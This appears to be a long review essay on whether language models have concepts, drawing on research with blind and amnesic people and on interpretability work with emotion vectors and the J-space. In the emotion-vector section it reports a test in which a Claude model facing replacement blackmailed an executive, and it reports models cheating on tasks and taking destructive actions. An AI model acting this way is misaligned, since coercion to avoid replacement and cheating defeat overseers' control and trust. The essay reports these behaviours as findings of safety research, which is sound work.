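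A better test is whether people lose a concept when they lose the relevant sensory or motor ability. Mahon and Caramazza point to people with apraxia, who can no longer use familiar objects correctly after brain damage. Some of them can't use a hammer but can still name it and explain what it is for. This is good evidence that people can keep the concept of a hammer without being able to use one. It does not refute Barsalou's theory, because they may still be able to simulate how a hammer looks and sounds. But if simulation in any remaining sense is enough to keep the concept, it is hard to say what evidence would refute the theory, and Barsalou himself criticises amodal theories for being able to explain any result after the fact.

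As an alternative, Mahon and Caramazza propose grounding by interaction, in which concepts are amodal but sensory and motor information enriches them on particular occasions. For example, someone might recall the taste of lemon when deciding whether a sauce needs it, but not when checking the price of lemons.

*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) distinguishes two versions of concept empiricism. The weak version holds that sensory representations are part of some concepts, such as red, while the strong version holds that they are part of all concepts, including the number two. According to Chalmers, the current consensus is that people use both modal (sensory) and amodal (non-sensory) representations, and the evidence strongly favours amodal ones for abstract subjects such as mathematics. Critics need the strong version to argue that a text-only language model has no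 concepts at all. The weak version would still be a reason to doubt that the model has a full concept of red or sour.

### What people born blind know about colour

John Locke thought that no explanation could give a blind person an understanding of colour. He suggested that a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow but take "yellow" to mean something about their texture. Colour is a good test of concept empiricism because people can't hear or touch it, so someone born blind has to learn about it mostly from language.

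Locke was too pessimistic about what blind people can know about colour. In experiments comparing colour names, blind adults tend to judge red closer to orange than to green. *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of research on abstract concepts, reports that they also know that colours form a circle. They even share some of sighted people's odder associations. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did.

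Someone could learn which colours are similar without knowing how colour relates to anything else. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) therefore studied how 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people reason about the causes of colour. Participants named a common colour for each of 54 kinds of object and judged how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Some objects were natural, such as strawberries. Others were manufactured, and their colour either served a purpose, as with stop signs, or did not, as with cars.

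The blind participants agreed much less about the colours themselves. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of them gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with nearly all the sighted participants. Yet both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two cars.

The researchers then tested whether participants could apply this reasoning to invented objects. They asked them to imagine finding objects on a remote island, such as a green gem that the islanders used for power or a yellow device for spraying chemicals in the home. Participants then judged whether the next object of that kind would be the same colour. The two groups again gave similar answers, although neither could have memorised facts about these objects.

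Participants also explained why objects have the colours they do. For natural objects, about a third of each group said that they just are that way. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind participant who believed that polar bears are black and explained that the colour would absorb heat and keep them warm. This is the clearest example of separate kinds of knowledge, because the participant had the fact wrong but still used colour sensibly in the explanation. A person who thought that "black" meant a texture could hardly have given that explanation.

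These results are strong evidence that people can learn to reason about colour without seeing it. They don't show that a blind person's concept of red is the same as a sighted person's, because someone can know how colours are related and what causes them without knowing what red looks like. Another experiment on reasoning won't settle whether knowing what red looks like is part of the concept or only something sighted people know in addition, because that depends on how we define concepts.

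### Inferring what animals look like

Blind people could in principle learn about appearance by memorising what sighted people tell them. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) tested this explanation on 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35. Participants sorted cards naming 30 animals, in print or Braille, into piles by shape, then skin texture, then colour. They also ordered animals by size and height.

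The researchers compared how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile. The correlation between the blind and sighted groups, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people made piles of white, pink and grey animals, but the blind group showed no such pattern. Blind people did worst on colour even though it was the easiest of the three for sighted people to put into words. If blind people had learned mainly from descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

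Kim and colleagues conclude that the blind participants mostly worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers. This works badly for colour, because closely related animals often differ in colour. Polar bears, for example, are white like swans but unlike grizzly bears. The conclusion seems sound, although the experiment measured how easily people can describe colours, not how often they do. Sighted people might rarely mention that elephants are grey because they assume everyone knows.

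The group averages also hide differences between individuals. The two groups' average size rankings were almost the same, but individual blind participants agreed with the sighted reference ranking on only about half of the distinctions, compared with 81% for sighted individuals. When sorting animals by shape, only sighted people put bears, gorillas and sloths in a separate pile from other four-legged animals. A more recent study, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, similarly found that when participants mimed and described objects and animals, blind people shared much of sighted people's knowledge but differed in details that reflected their own experience, especially about animals.

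Blind people can infer what an object looks like from causal knowledge as well as from its category. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. Half of the 60 objects, such as a book of fairy tales, benefit from having many colours, while the other half, such as an instruction manual, do not. Both groups gave higher numbers for the objects that benefit, and blind participants explained, for instance, that colours attract children's attention.

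The researchers put the same questions to a text-only version of GPT-4. Its estimates correlated with those of blind and sighted individuals at about 0.5 on average, while blind individuals' estimates correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average. So text contains a good deal of information about how colourful things are. But the differences that GPT-4 gave between paired objects, such as the book and the manual, matched those of blind people but not those of sighted people. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 uses anything like a causal theory. It justified its answer about manuals with the words "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one, so its explanations are unreliable evidence of how it reached its answers.

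### Colour knowledge in the brain

If sighted people partly re-enact seeing a colour when they use their knowledge of it, the brain should store that knowledge differently in people who have never seen. Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues tested this in 2020 by scanning the brains of sighted people and people blind from birth or early childhood. They looked for areas where patterns of activity reflected what participants knew about the colours of objects. In sighted people, these areas included some involved in perceiving colour. An area towards the front of the left temporal lobe reflected colour knowledge in both groups.

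The researchers concluded that sighted people store knowledge of colour in two forms, one from the senses and one from language and reasoning. This suggests that Barsalou and his opponents each describe part of the system. Mahon and Caramazza could reply that activity in sighted people's visual areas only accompanies their knowledge, since a scan can't show that the knowledge depends on that activity. But the brain area that blind and sighted people share is harder to explain under strong concept empiricism, because blind people have no experience of colour to re-enact.

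The brain's organisation of knowledge about living things also develops without sight. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports specialised responses to living things in the brains of people born blind, even though they judged the similarity between birds differently from sighted people. Two people's concepts may therefore differ in detail even when they use similar areas of the brain.

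### Why blindness is only a partial test

People born blind still have a body, their other senses, and needs such as hunger. They can hold a robin's feather, hear birds and feel the warmth of the sun. Strong concept empiricists can say that a blind person's concept of red re-enacts other experiences, such as warmth or the sound of the word. Having concepts might require at least one sense, even if it doesn't require any particular one.

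Even Helen Keller had touch, taste, smell and sensations from her own body. Chalmers knows of no one who has lacked every sense from birth, and thinks such a person would very likely never develop the ability to think. So no study of people can show that a system without any senses could have concepts. But the studies do weaken the argument that a language model can't have any concept of colour because it has never seen colours.

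Comparisons between blind people and language models are also unfair to blind people. A large model trains on far more text than anyone could hear or read in a lifetime, so it should easily output that bananas are yellow. The blind participants' mistake about bananas doesn't mean they understand colour less well than a model does, since they worked out how colour varies and why from much less language.

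### Remembering events and knowing facts

Another objection to calling a model's states concepts is that the model has no personal past. Dehaene and Naccache count this among the key differences between Claude and a human mind. Whether it matters here depends on which kind of memory concepts require.

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory in 1972. Episodic memory is memory of events in one's own past, such as a particular afternoon spent picking lemons. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as the fact that lemons are sour. People usually have this knowledge without recalling when they learned it. Both kinds of memory differ from a state that merely persists. A scar can last for decades without being a memory, and a phone number that someone repeats to themselves may be remembered only until they dial it.

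Tulving's best-known evidence came from a Canadian man, known as K.C., who suffered brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was 30. He could not recall any event from his life, before or after the accident. He still had much of his general knowledge and could play chess. He knew where his family's summer cottage was but could not remember ever being there. In later experiments, he slowly learned new facts through repetition, although he did not remember the learning sessions.

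K.C. had already had 30 years to form concepts, so his case doesn't show whether people need episodic memory to acquire them as well as to keep them. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues reported evidence that they don't. They studied three young people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering events. One had suffered the damage at birth, one at age four and one at age nine. None of them could give a reliable account of their day, and they had trouble finding their way around familiar places. But all three had attended mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge ranged from low average to average.

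Larry Squire and Stuart Zola objected that the three patients might have had some episodic memory left, which could have helped them learn. The objection is reasonable, since their amnesia was not total. But if acquiring concepts depended heavily on remembering events, damage from birth should have impaired general knowledge much more than it did. The cases make it unlikely that a concept of lemons has to include a memory of any particular lemon.

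People with semantic dementia have nearly the opposite problem. The disease destroys tissue towards the front of the temporal lobes, and people gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. Someone may at first call a zebra a horse and later recognise neither, yet still remember last week's outing fairly well. People with the disease also do badly at matching pictures or connecting an animal with its sound, so the loss affects more than words. Many researchers therefore think that the damaged area combines knowledge from all the senses, which is hard to reconcile with a purely perceptual theory of concepts. This area is near the one that Wang, Bi and colleagues found in both blind and sighted people.

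Semantic dementia takes away people's ability to sort, recognise and reason about kinds of things, while K.C.'s amnesia mostly did not. So concepts depend on something like semantic memory, and a state does not count as a concept merely because it persists over time.

### Weights, context and stored notes

A language model's weights are the closest thing it has to semantic memory. They determine what the model can output about lemons, but training does not normally record when or from which text the model learned a fact. Training also resembles the slow, repetitive way K.C. learned new facts. The main difference is that a person can add a fact to semantic memory after hearing it once, while an ordinary conversation does not change a model's weights. This difference limits how a model acquires concepts, but it is not a reason to deny that the model already has some.

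The context window is the text that a model can process at one time, including earlier parts of the conversation. It lets a model use a word that a user has just made up. If the user defines a "dorrel" as any fruit too sour to eat raw, the model can classify lemons and limes as dorrels, but only while the definition remains in the context. The context window is therefore more like working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, than like semantic memory, although it can hold far more than working memory. Such a temporary ability is not what people usually mean by having a concept, though whether it counts as one is partly a matter of definition.

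Developers can also give a model a memory store, a set of notes or past conversations that software keeps and later adds to the context. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) describes an imagined agent that reads, writes and edits files for this purpose. Such a store resembles episodic memory in that it can contain information about past events, but a file doesn't provide the sense of reliving an event that Tulving thought episodic memory involves. If K.C. had read in a diary that he went to the cottage in July, he would have learned a fact about his past without remembering the visit.

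Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if the person relies on it in the right way. On that view, a model's memory store might be part of its memory too. Such a store would help a model keep track of particular people and events, but it matters little to whether the model has a concept of lemons, since people can apparently keep that concept without remembering any event in their lives.

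### Thinking without any senses

Studies of people can't show whether a thinker could do without all the senses, so Chalmers uses a thought experiment. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created floating in empty space, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs, who would still know that he existed. Avicenna's man has senses that he isn't using, whereas Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense anything and lacks even mental images.

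Chalmers argues that a pure thinker is possible because we can conceive of one without any obvious contradiction, such as one that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He looks for such a reason in theories that connect thought to the senses, the body or the environment. Ruling out a pure thinker would require that all thoughts depend on these things, but he argues that each theory has good evidence only that some do.

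A pure thinker could also think about itself, causes, and whether anything outside it exists. It could not fully grasp concepts such as red, painful and loud, and probably not walking or dancing either. Chalmers compares it with the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. He also thinks it could not have the concept of Barack Obama, because it has no connection to him.

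Language would remove some of these limits. A thinker that exchanged text with people could learn about Obama as most people do, by hearing or reading about him. It would still have only a partial concept of red, borrowed from people who can see, much as Burge's patient has a concept of arthritis that he partly misunderstands. Chalmers concludes that having text as its only input does not by itself prevent a system from thinking, but he does not claim that language models are thinkers of this kind.

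The most serious objection is that the description of a pure thinker assumes what critics dispute. Saying that it judges that one plus one is two assumes that its states are about numbers, and Harnad asked what could make them about anything. Chalmers does not offer a full theory of content, but he suggests that a concept's role in thought can fix its meaning for logic, mathematics and causation. That is plausible for arithmetic, where the meaning of a concept depends largely on the inferences it is used in. It is less clear how a pure thinker could represent anything specific about the outside world, given Newman's point that a purely abstract structure fits almost any set of objects. Chalmers lets pure thinkers have the concepts of cause and law, which narrows the range of objects that fit, but that answer works only if their states can be about causes without any contact with them.

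Someone who accepts strong concept empiricism could also reply that pure thinkers only seem conceivable because we don't know enough about thinking, just as people before modern chemistry could have imagined water without hydrogen. Chalmers accepts that a discovery about the hidden nature of thought could defeat his argument, but he thinks current science offers no good candidate. He points out that even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have amodal concepts. So Barsalou's theory of human concepts can't support the objection from the senses without a reason why any other thinker would have to work the same way.

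Before an image model processes a photograph, software turns it into numbers. In principle, someone could write out the same information as text for a text-only model. Chalmers asks why such a small difference in format should give the image model a sensory concept of red but not the text-only model. He tentatively suggests that processing the text version may count as a kind of sensing. One could equally conclude that neither model senses anything, an answer he also considers.

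### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. They define grounding as a consistent, causal connection between symbols and things outside them, and embodiment as presence in physical space. They treat an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict events, understands causes and learns from experience. In their view, prediction doesn't need grounding, while the other three need grounding but not a body.

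They argue that an agent has to act and observe what changes to learn what causes what, and that it can do this in a digital environment with consistent rules. They imagine a language model that browses the internet, writes its own tools and tries to earn a set amount of money by selling software. It can compare what each method earns and change its plans. A human partner sets the goal, transfers the money and gets past checks that block automated users.

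An agent like this would deal directly with prices, files and websites, so it would have a better claim to first-hand concepts of them than a model trained only on text. It could find out that a shop had sold out of lemons by trying to order some, but its information about how lemons taste would still come second-hand from people who had eaten them.

Critics who connect thought with life can object that the agent has no stake in its goal. People value money because it buys food and shelter, while the agent pursues it only because someone set that goal. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is another difficult, long-term goal, and that a digital agent could have one equally demanding. This is a fair answer if motivation means ranking some outcomes above others, but not if the critic means that outcomes must be good or bad for the agent itself. That requirement concerns what the agent undergoes,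 and nothing in the studies of blindness or amnesia shows that having a concept of money depends on it.

Ma and Narayanan accept that physical intuition may require a body in practice, but argue that an agent can be intelligent without that intuition. They may be right, but it does not follow that a bodiless agent could have every concept a person has. Someone who thinks the concept of heaviness depends on having lifted things can agree with them about intelligence and still deny that the agent has that concept.

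## Experiments on concept representations inside language models

People born blind learn from language which colours are similar, and researchers have looked for the same kind of knowledge in models trained on text. Early experiments mostly compared a model's representations with structure in the world, such as similarities among colours. Later experiments also changed the representations to test whether the model uses them.

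### Colour, space and time

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors that language models had learned for colour words with a standard colour space, in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The two sets of distances matched better than chance, and warm colours matched better than cool ones. How well a colour matched depended partly on how people use its name, for example in fixed phrases. This was good evidence that text carries information about how colours look, but a model could have this structure without using it.

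Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick came closer to testing use in 2022. They described small grids in text, gave a model a few examples of what "left" meant in them, and tested it on related words such as "right". They did the same with colours. The smaller models did badly, but the largest version of GPT-3 applied several words correctly without being given an example of them. As with the four colours on a circle, a few examples were enough to connect a whole set of related words to something new. The grids were text, though, so the model had connected its words only to descriptions of positions, not to positions in a room.

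In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes on the activations of Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. One probe could estimate the latitude and longitude of a named place, and others could estimate when historical figures had lived or when artworks had appeared. Probes alone could not show whether Llama 2 used this information, but a later experiment by Yida Chen and colleagues with the coordinates of cities supplied part of the missing evidence.

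### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Researchers looking for colour or latitude have to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders remove that need. In a common version, the autoencoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers f, then tries to rebuild the activation from it:

f = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Df + c

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

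‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation. The second penalises using many features at once, so most entries of f are zero for any given text. Each column of D is a direction in the model's activations, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it.

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers reported a Golden Gate Bridge feature, which they found using an autoencoder with about 34 million features trained on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. When they raised the feature to ten times its normal maximum, a value that never occurs in ordinary use, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public try a version of this altered model for a day.

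Some features may reflect the autoencoder more than the model. The penalty on active features favours a description with few parts, even if the model's own processing doesn't divide up that way. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on models with random weights, and the resulting features scored about as well on automated measures of interpretability as features from trained models. A random model has learned nothing, so an easily labelled feature is weak evidence that a model has learned a concept. The evidence has to come instead from testing whether a feature responds to the same thing in different forms. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the bridge's English name, its Japanese name and a photograph of it, which random weights would not explain.

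### Unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for the difference between events that rarely happen and events that cannot happen in the activations of several small and medium-sized models. Writers seldom spell out this difference. The study used four categories of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, and chilling it with fire is impossible. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because the words do not describe anything that could be true or false.

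The sentences came from *Shades of Zero* (2025), a study of how people and models tell these categories apart. By its estimates, sentences from all four categories are about equally common in ordinary text, so a model could not sort them by frequency alone. For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues averaged the differences between activations at the final full stop, then tested whether the resulting vector could sort pairs of new sentences.

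The researchers built their vectors partly from violations of physics, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, but tested them on new sentences that violated biology, such as a person being born with two wings. Another test compared "The teacher bought the laptop" with "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences contain the same words, so a method that relied only on which words occurred could not tell them apart.

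In models with at least two billion weights, the vectors sorted the new sentences at least as well as probability did, and sometimes much better. This comparison matters because the main rival explanation was that the model simply gives stranger sentences a lower probability, and *Shades of Zero* had found that probability separates the four categories in its own sentences. The vectors did worse in smaller models, where probability was better at separating probable events from inconceivable ones.

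Lepori and colleagues also used the vectors to predict where people disagree, by estimating what share of people would call an event possible. For staying awake for five hours, five days and five years, one model's vectors gave estimates of 94%, 67% and 25%, while the actual shares were 100%, 53% and 5%. Estimates based on sentence probability were about 60% for all three. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, but the vectors also fit better than sentence probability across their three sets of human judgments.

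So the models had learned a distinction that goes well beyond which words occur together. The evidence that they use it is weaker, since the researchers describe their steering results as preliminary. As in the example of Poland's capital, even perfect evidence that the models use the vectors would not settle whether the vectors represent what can happen or what people write about as if it could happen.

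### How Anthropic extracted its emotion vectors

Emotions are a harder case because people know them by feeling them. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., April 2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a chef receiving a harsh review. This produced about 205,000 stories. The researchers told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about fear had to convey it through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances.

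The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should have been apparent. They subtracted the average for all the emotions from the average for each one to get a first version of that emotion's vector.

They cleaned the vectors because irrelevant properties of the text sometimes affected the scores. To find such properties, they had the model write dialogues with no emotional content and worked out the directions u₁, u₂, … along which its activations varied most on them, taking enough directions to cover half of the variation. They then removed those directions from each emotion vector v:

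v′ = v − Σ (v · uₖ) uₖ

If neutral dialogues differ greatly along some direction, that direction probably has little to do with emotion. The main results were similar without removing such directions. This cleaning cannot remove everything, though, and the researchers think some quirks of the stories probably still affect the vectors.

On documents unrelated to the stories, each vector scored high on passages that expressed its emotion. The vectors also responded to requests that implied an emotion without naming it. A request from a user whose dog had died activated "sad", and one from a user who had received an eviction notice activated "desperate". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues) found emotion representations in models other than Claude, across various families and sizes.

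### The Tylenol test

A system that only matched words might also connect "eviction" with "desperate", because the two occur in similar texts. To test whether the model was doing more than this, the researchers wrote a message in which a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and changed only the number of milligrams. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers.

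In another version, the user feels great, has no more pain and wants help getting more Tylenol. The researchers compared a dose of 1,000 milligrams with one of 8,000. The early layers showed no clear difference between the two. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, although the user's words were equally cheerful in both.

Matching emotional words cannot explain this, because the number 8,000 is not frightening in itself and 8,000 steps would be harmless. The model has to combine the number with the unit and the drug, and the result goes against the mood of the message. The results for negation were similar. In early layers, a vector responded to its emotion word whether or not the user reported having the feeling, but by the late layers its response to the negated version had dropped to nearly zero. The model may well have learned about overdoses from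 medical writing, but using that knowledge to interpret a new message takes more than matching words.

### Emotion vectors and choices

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect choices, since people do more with the concept of fear than recognise it in a message. They described 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer from each pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They used the answers to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

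The activity of an emotion vector while the model processed a description predicted the activity's score. The correlation was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". To find out whether the vectors had any causal influence, the researchers added them to the activations for half of the activities and left the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, a gain of 212 points would raise the chance of choosing one of them to

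1 / (1 + 10^(−212/400)) ≈ 0.77

A loss of 303 points would lower it to about 0.15. The researchers did this with 35 vectors. The vectors that had correlated most strongly with the scores also tended to change them most (r = 0.85).

The questions did not mention emotions, so the result is evidence that the model uses the same representation in a different kind of task. However, the added vectors were large, about half the typical size of an activation, and may have made the model process a dull task as if the text had described a delightful one. The model also chose only between descriptions of activities and never carried out any of them.

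Smaller changes also affected the model's behavior in longer tasks. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without an added vector, it blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding a "desperate" vector at most a tenth the size of a typical activation made blackmail considerably more common, while adding a "calm" vector made it rarer. One vector thus affected which words the model was likely to produce, how it handled messages and what it did in a simulated job, and these results together are better evidence for a concept than any one of them alone.

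### Emotions or situations

The vectors might still have the wrong labels. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the model mainly represents situations, such as having few options left or being under observation. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperation would partly match the model's representation of having few options left. Steering with the vector would then work because of that overlap. The method would miss any feature of the situation that does not correspond to one of the 171 emotions.

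Some of Peiris's evidence comes from the system card, or safety report, for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely and vectors for negative emotions made them less likely. In another, the "desperate" vector became more active before the model cheated on a task. A vector for being a perfectionist, a personality trait, had much the same effect as one for paranoia. Peiris thinks both vectors had this effect because they put the model into a situation that calls for care.

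Other parts of the argument are weaker. Peiris finds it anomalous that the activation of the "satisfied" vector rose while the model was presenting an incorrect proof, but people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. Peiris also expects desperation to be visible in the output if it causes cheating. Steering with "desperate" instead produced composed, methodical cheating, but desperate people can be methodical too.

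The objection to the method is harder to answer, because rising doses of Tylenol make a situation more dangerous as well as more frightening. The test therefore cannot show whether a vector represents fear or danger. Peiris suggests comparing emotion vectors with features from sparse autoencoders on the same episodes. Stories with only fear or only danger would also help, such as one about somebody terrified of a moth and another about a calm climber on a cliff. If Peiris is right, the model would still have representations that it uses across many tasks, but "fear" would be a poor name for one of them.

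### Feelings, lasting states and hunger

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person and depend on representations of emotion concepts. They state that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects even to the functional claim, because human emotions reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, while the vectors only modulate the output. That is a reasonable objection to the word "emotion", but a model could have the concept of an emotion without having the emotion, just as it could have the concept of hunger without being hungry.

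The researchers also found no lasting emotional state. The vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, and the same vector serves for the user, the assistant and a character in a story. A high score on "afraid" may therefore reflect the fear of a user or character rather than the assistant's. To look for a lasting state, the researchers trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, including in dialogues where the character hid it or talked about something else. Accuracy on new dialogues of the same kinds ranged from 39% to 83%, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran the classifier on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. They allow that a lasting state could exist in a form their methods missed, and that the model can retrieve earlier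 emotional content through attention when needed.

Sofroniew and colleagues expect their method to work for many other concepts. They write that models presumably also represent hunger, fatigue and physical discomfort, and describe hunger and soreness as concepts that "do not readily apply to a language model". Their list of 171 words includes "sleepy" and "worn out". They extracted the vectors for "sleepy" and "afraid" in the same way, and nobody would take the vector for "sleepy" as evidence that Claude needs sleep. They singled out emotions because of how often those vectors influence the assistant's behaviour.

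### Concepts that never reach the output

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes its list of concepts from the model's vocabulary, whereas the researchers in the emotion study supplied the list themselves. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find, for every token, the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token at some point, even if not immediately.

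Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t would change the activation at the final layer, at that position and at later ones. It averages these effects over positions and over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

A direction might lead to the word "lemon" for reasons specific to one text, and averaging across texts removes most such cases. The lens multiplies an activation by J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual last step, which turns a vector into scores for tokens. This gives a ranked list of words. The lens can only find concepts that have a single token, and many concepts take several.

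In one test, Claude had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top word in the lens across a range of layers was "orange", with "lemon" sometimes near the top. Neither word appeared in the output.

To test whether the model uses such unspoken words, the researchers swapped one for another inside its activations. When the question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, a swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer rather than merely reading a trace of it from the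 "spider" vector.

A concept should also be useful for more than one question. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the same swap changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. They tested swaps for countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The answer matching the new concept came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. The result is mixed by the standard of Evans's Generality Constraint, because some concepts transferred flexibly across questions while others often failed. The lens may explain some of the failures, since the model might represent small numbers along directions that do not match the number words.

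### What a successful swap leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues call the space of these word-linked vectors the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available throughout the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the scientists who developed that theory, mention in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic's report was still changing in May and June 2026, partly in response to their questions.

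The J-space holds only a small part of what a model represents. The researchers built concept vectors without the lens, by recording activations when a user asked the model to talk about each concept. They then split each vector into the part that lay in the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, yet swapping it for another concept's put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 5%. A researcher who steered with the J-space part would therefore get good results and might easily mistake it for the whole representation.

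In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" vector with "French" at the tokens of the accompanying question. The model then named French as the language of the passage, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence hidden in the text. The results were similar for eight passages. Since the researchers changed only the question's tokens, the model could still draw on the passage itself. Even so, it must have been able to use the fact that the text was in Spanish without relying on the replaced vector. The vector that controls the model's answer about the language is therefore neither its only representation of Spanish nor the one it needs for writing Spanish.

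Removing the strongest J-space vectors at each position had similarly uneven effects. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text and find answers in a passage, but questions that required an unspoken intermediate step became nearly impossible under the heaviest version. Under a milder version, when the researchers asked the model to narrate its stream of consciousness, its answers stayed coherent but became detached and mechanical, with far fewer words for sensations and feelings. The same thing happened when they asked for the experience of a person waiting by the phone for bad news, so they had probably removed something the model needs for writing about anyone's experience. The change in the model's narration is therefore not good evidence that its earlier answers had described something real.

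## How closely model and human concepts match

A language model could use the same representation of lemons in many tasks and still organise its concepts quite differently from people. Psychologists study how people organise concepts by asking them to rate words, list properties or pick the odd one out of three, and researchers now give language models the same tasks. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) explains why the results matter to the debate about grounding. If the representations of grounded and ungrounded systems never differed measurably, there would be little basis for claiming that grounding matters. If they do differ, the two kinds of system cannot be equally good models of the human mind.

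### Ratings of senses and actions

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 English words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience something through each of six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions with five parts of the body.

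The models received almost the same instructions as the people. But when asked about the senses and the body, the models kept answering that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers changed the question from how much "you" experience something to how much human beings do. The study therefore measured how well a model can estimate human experience, and even a person born blind might do quite well on the questions about vision.

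The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness and 0.91 for how easy something is to imagine. Two of its better results for the senses and the body were 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand or arm actions.

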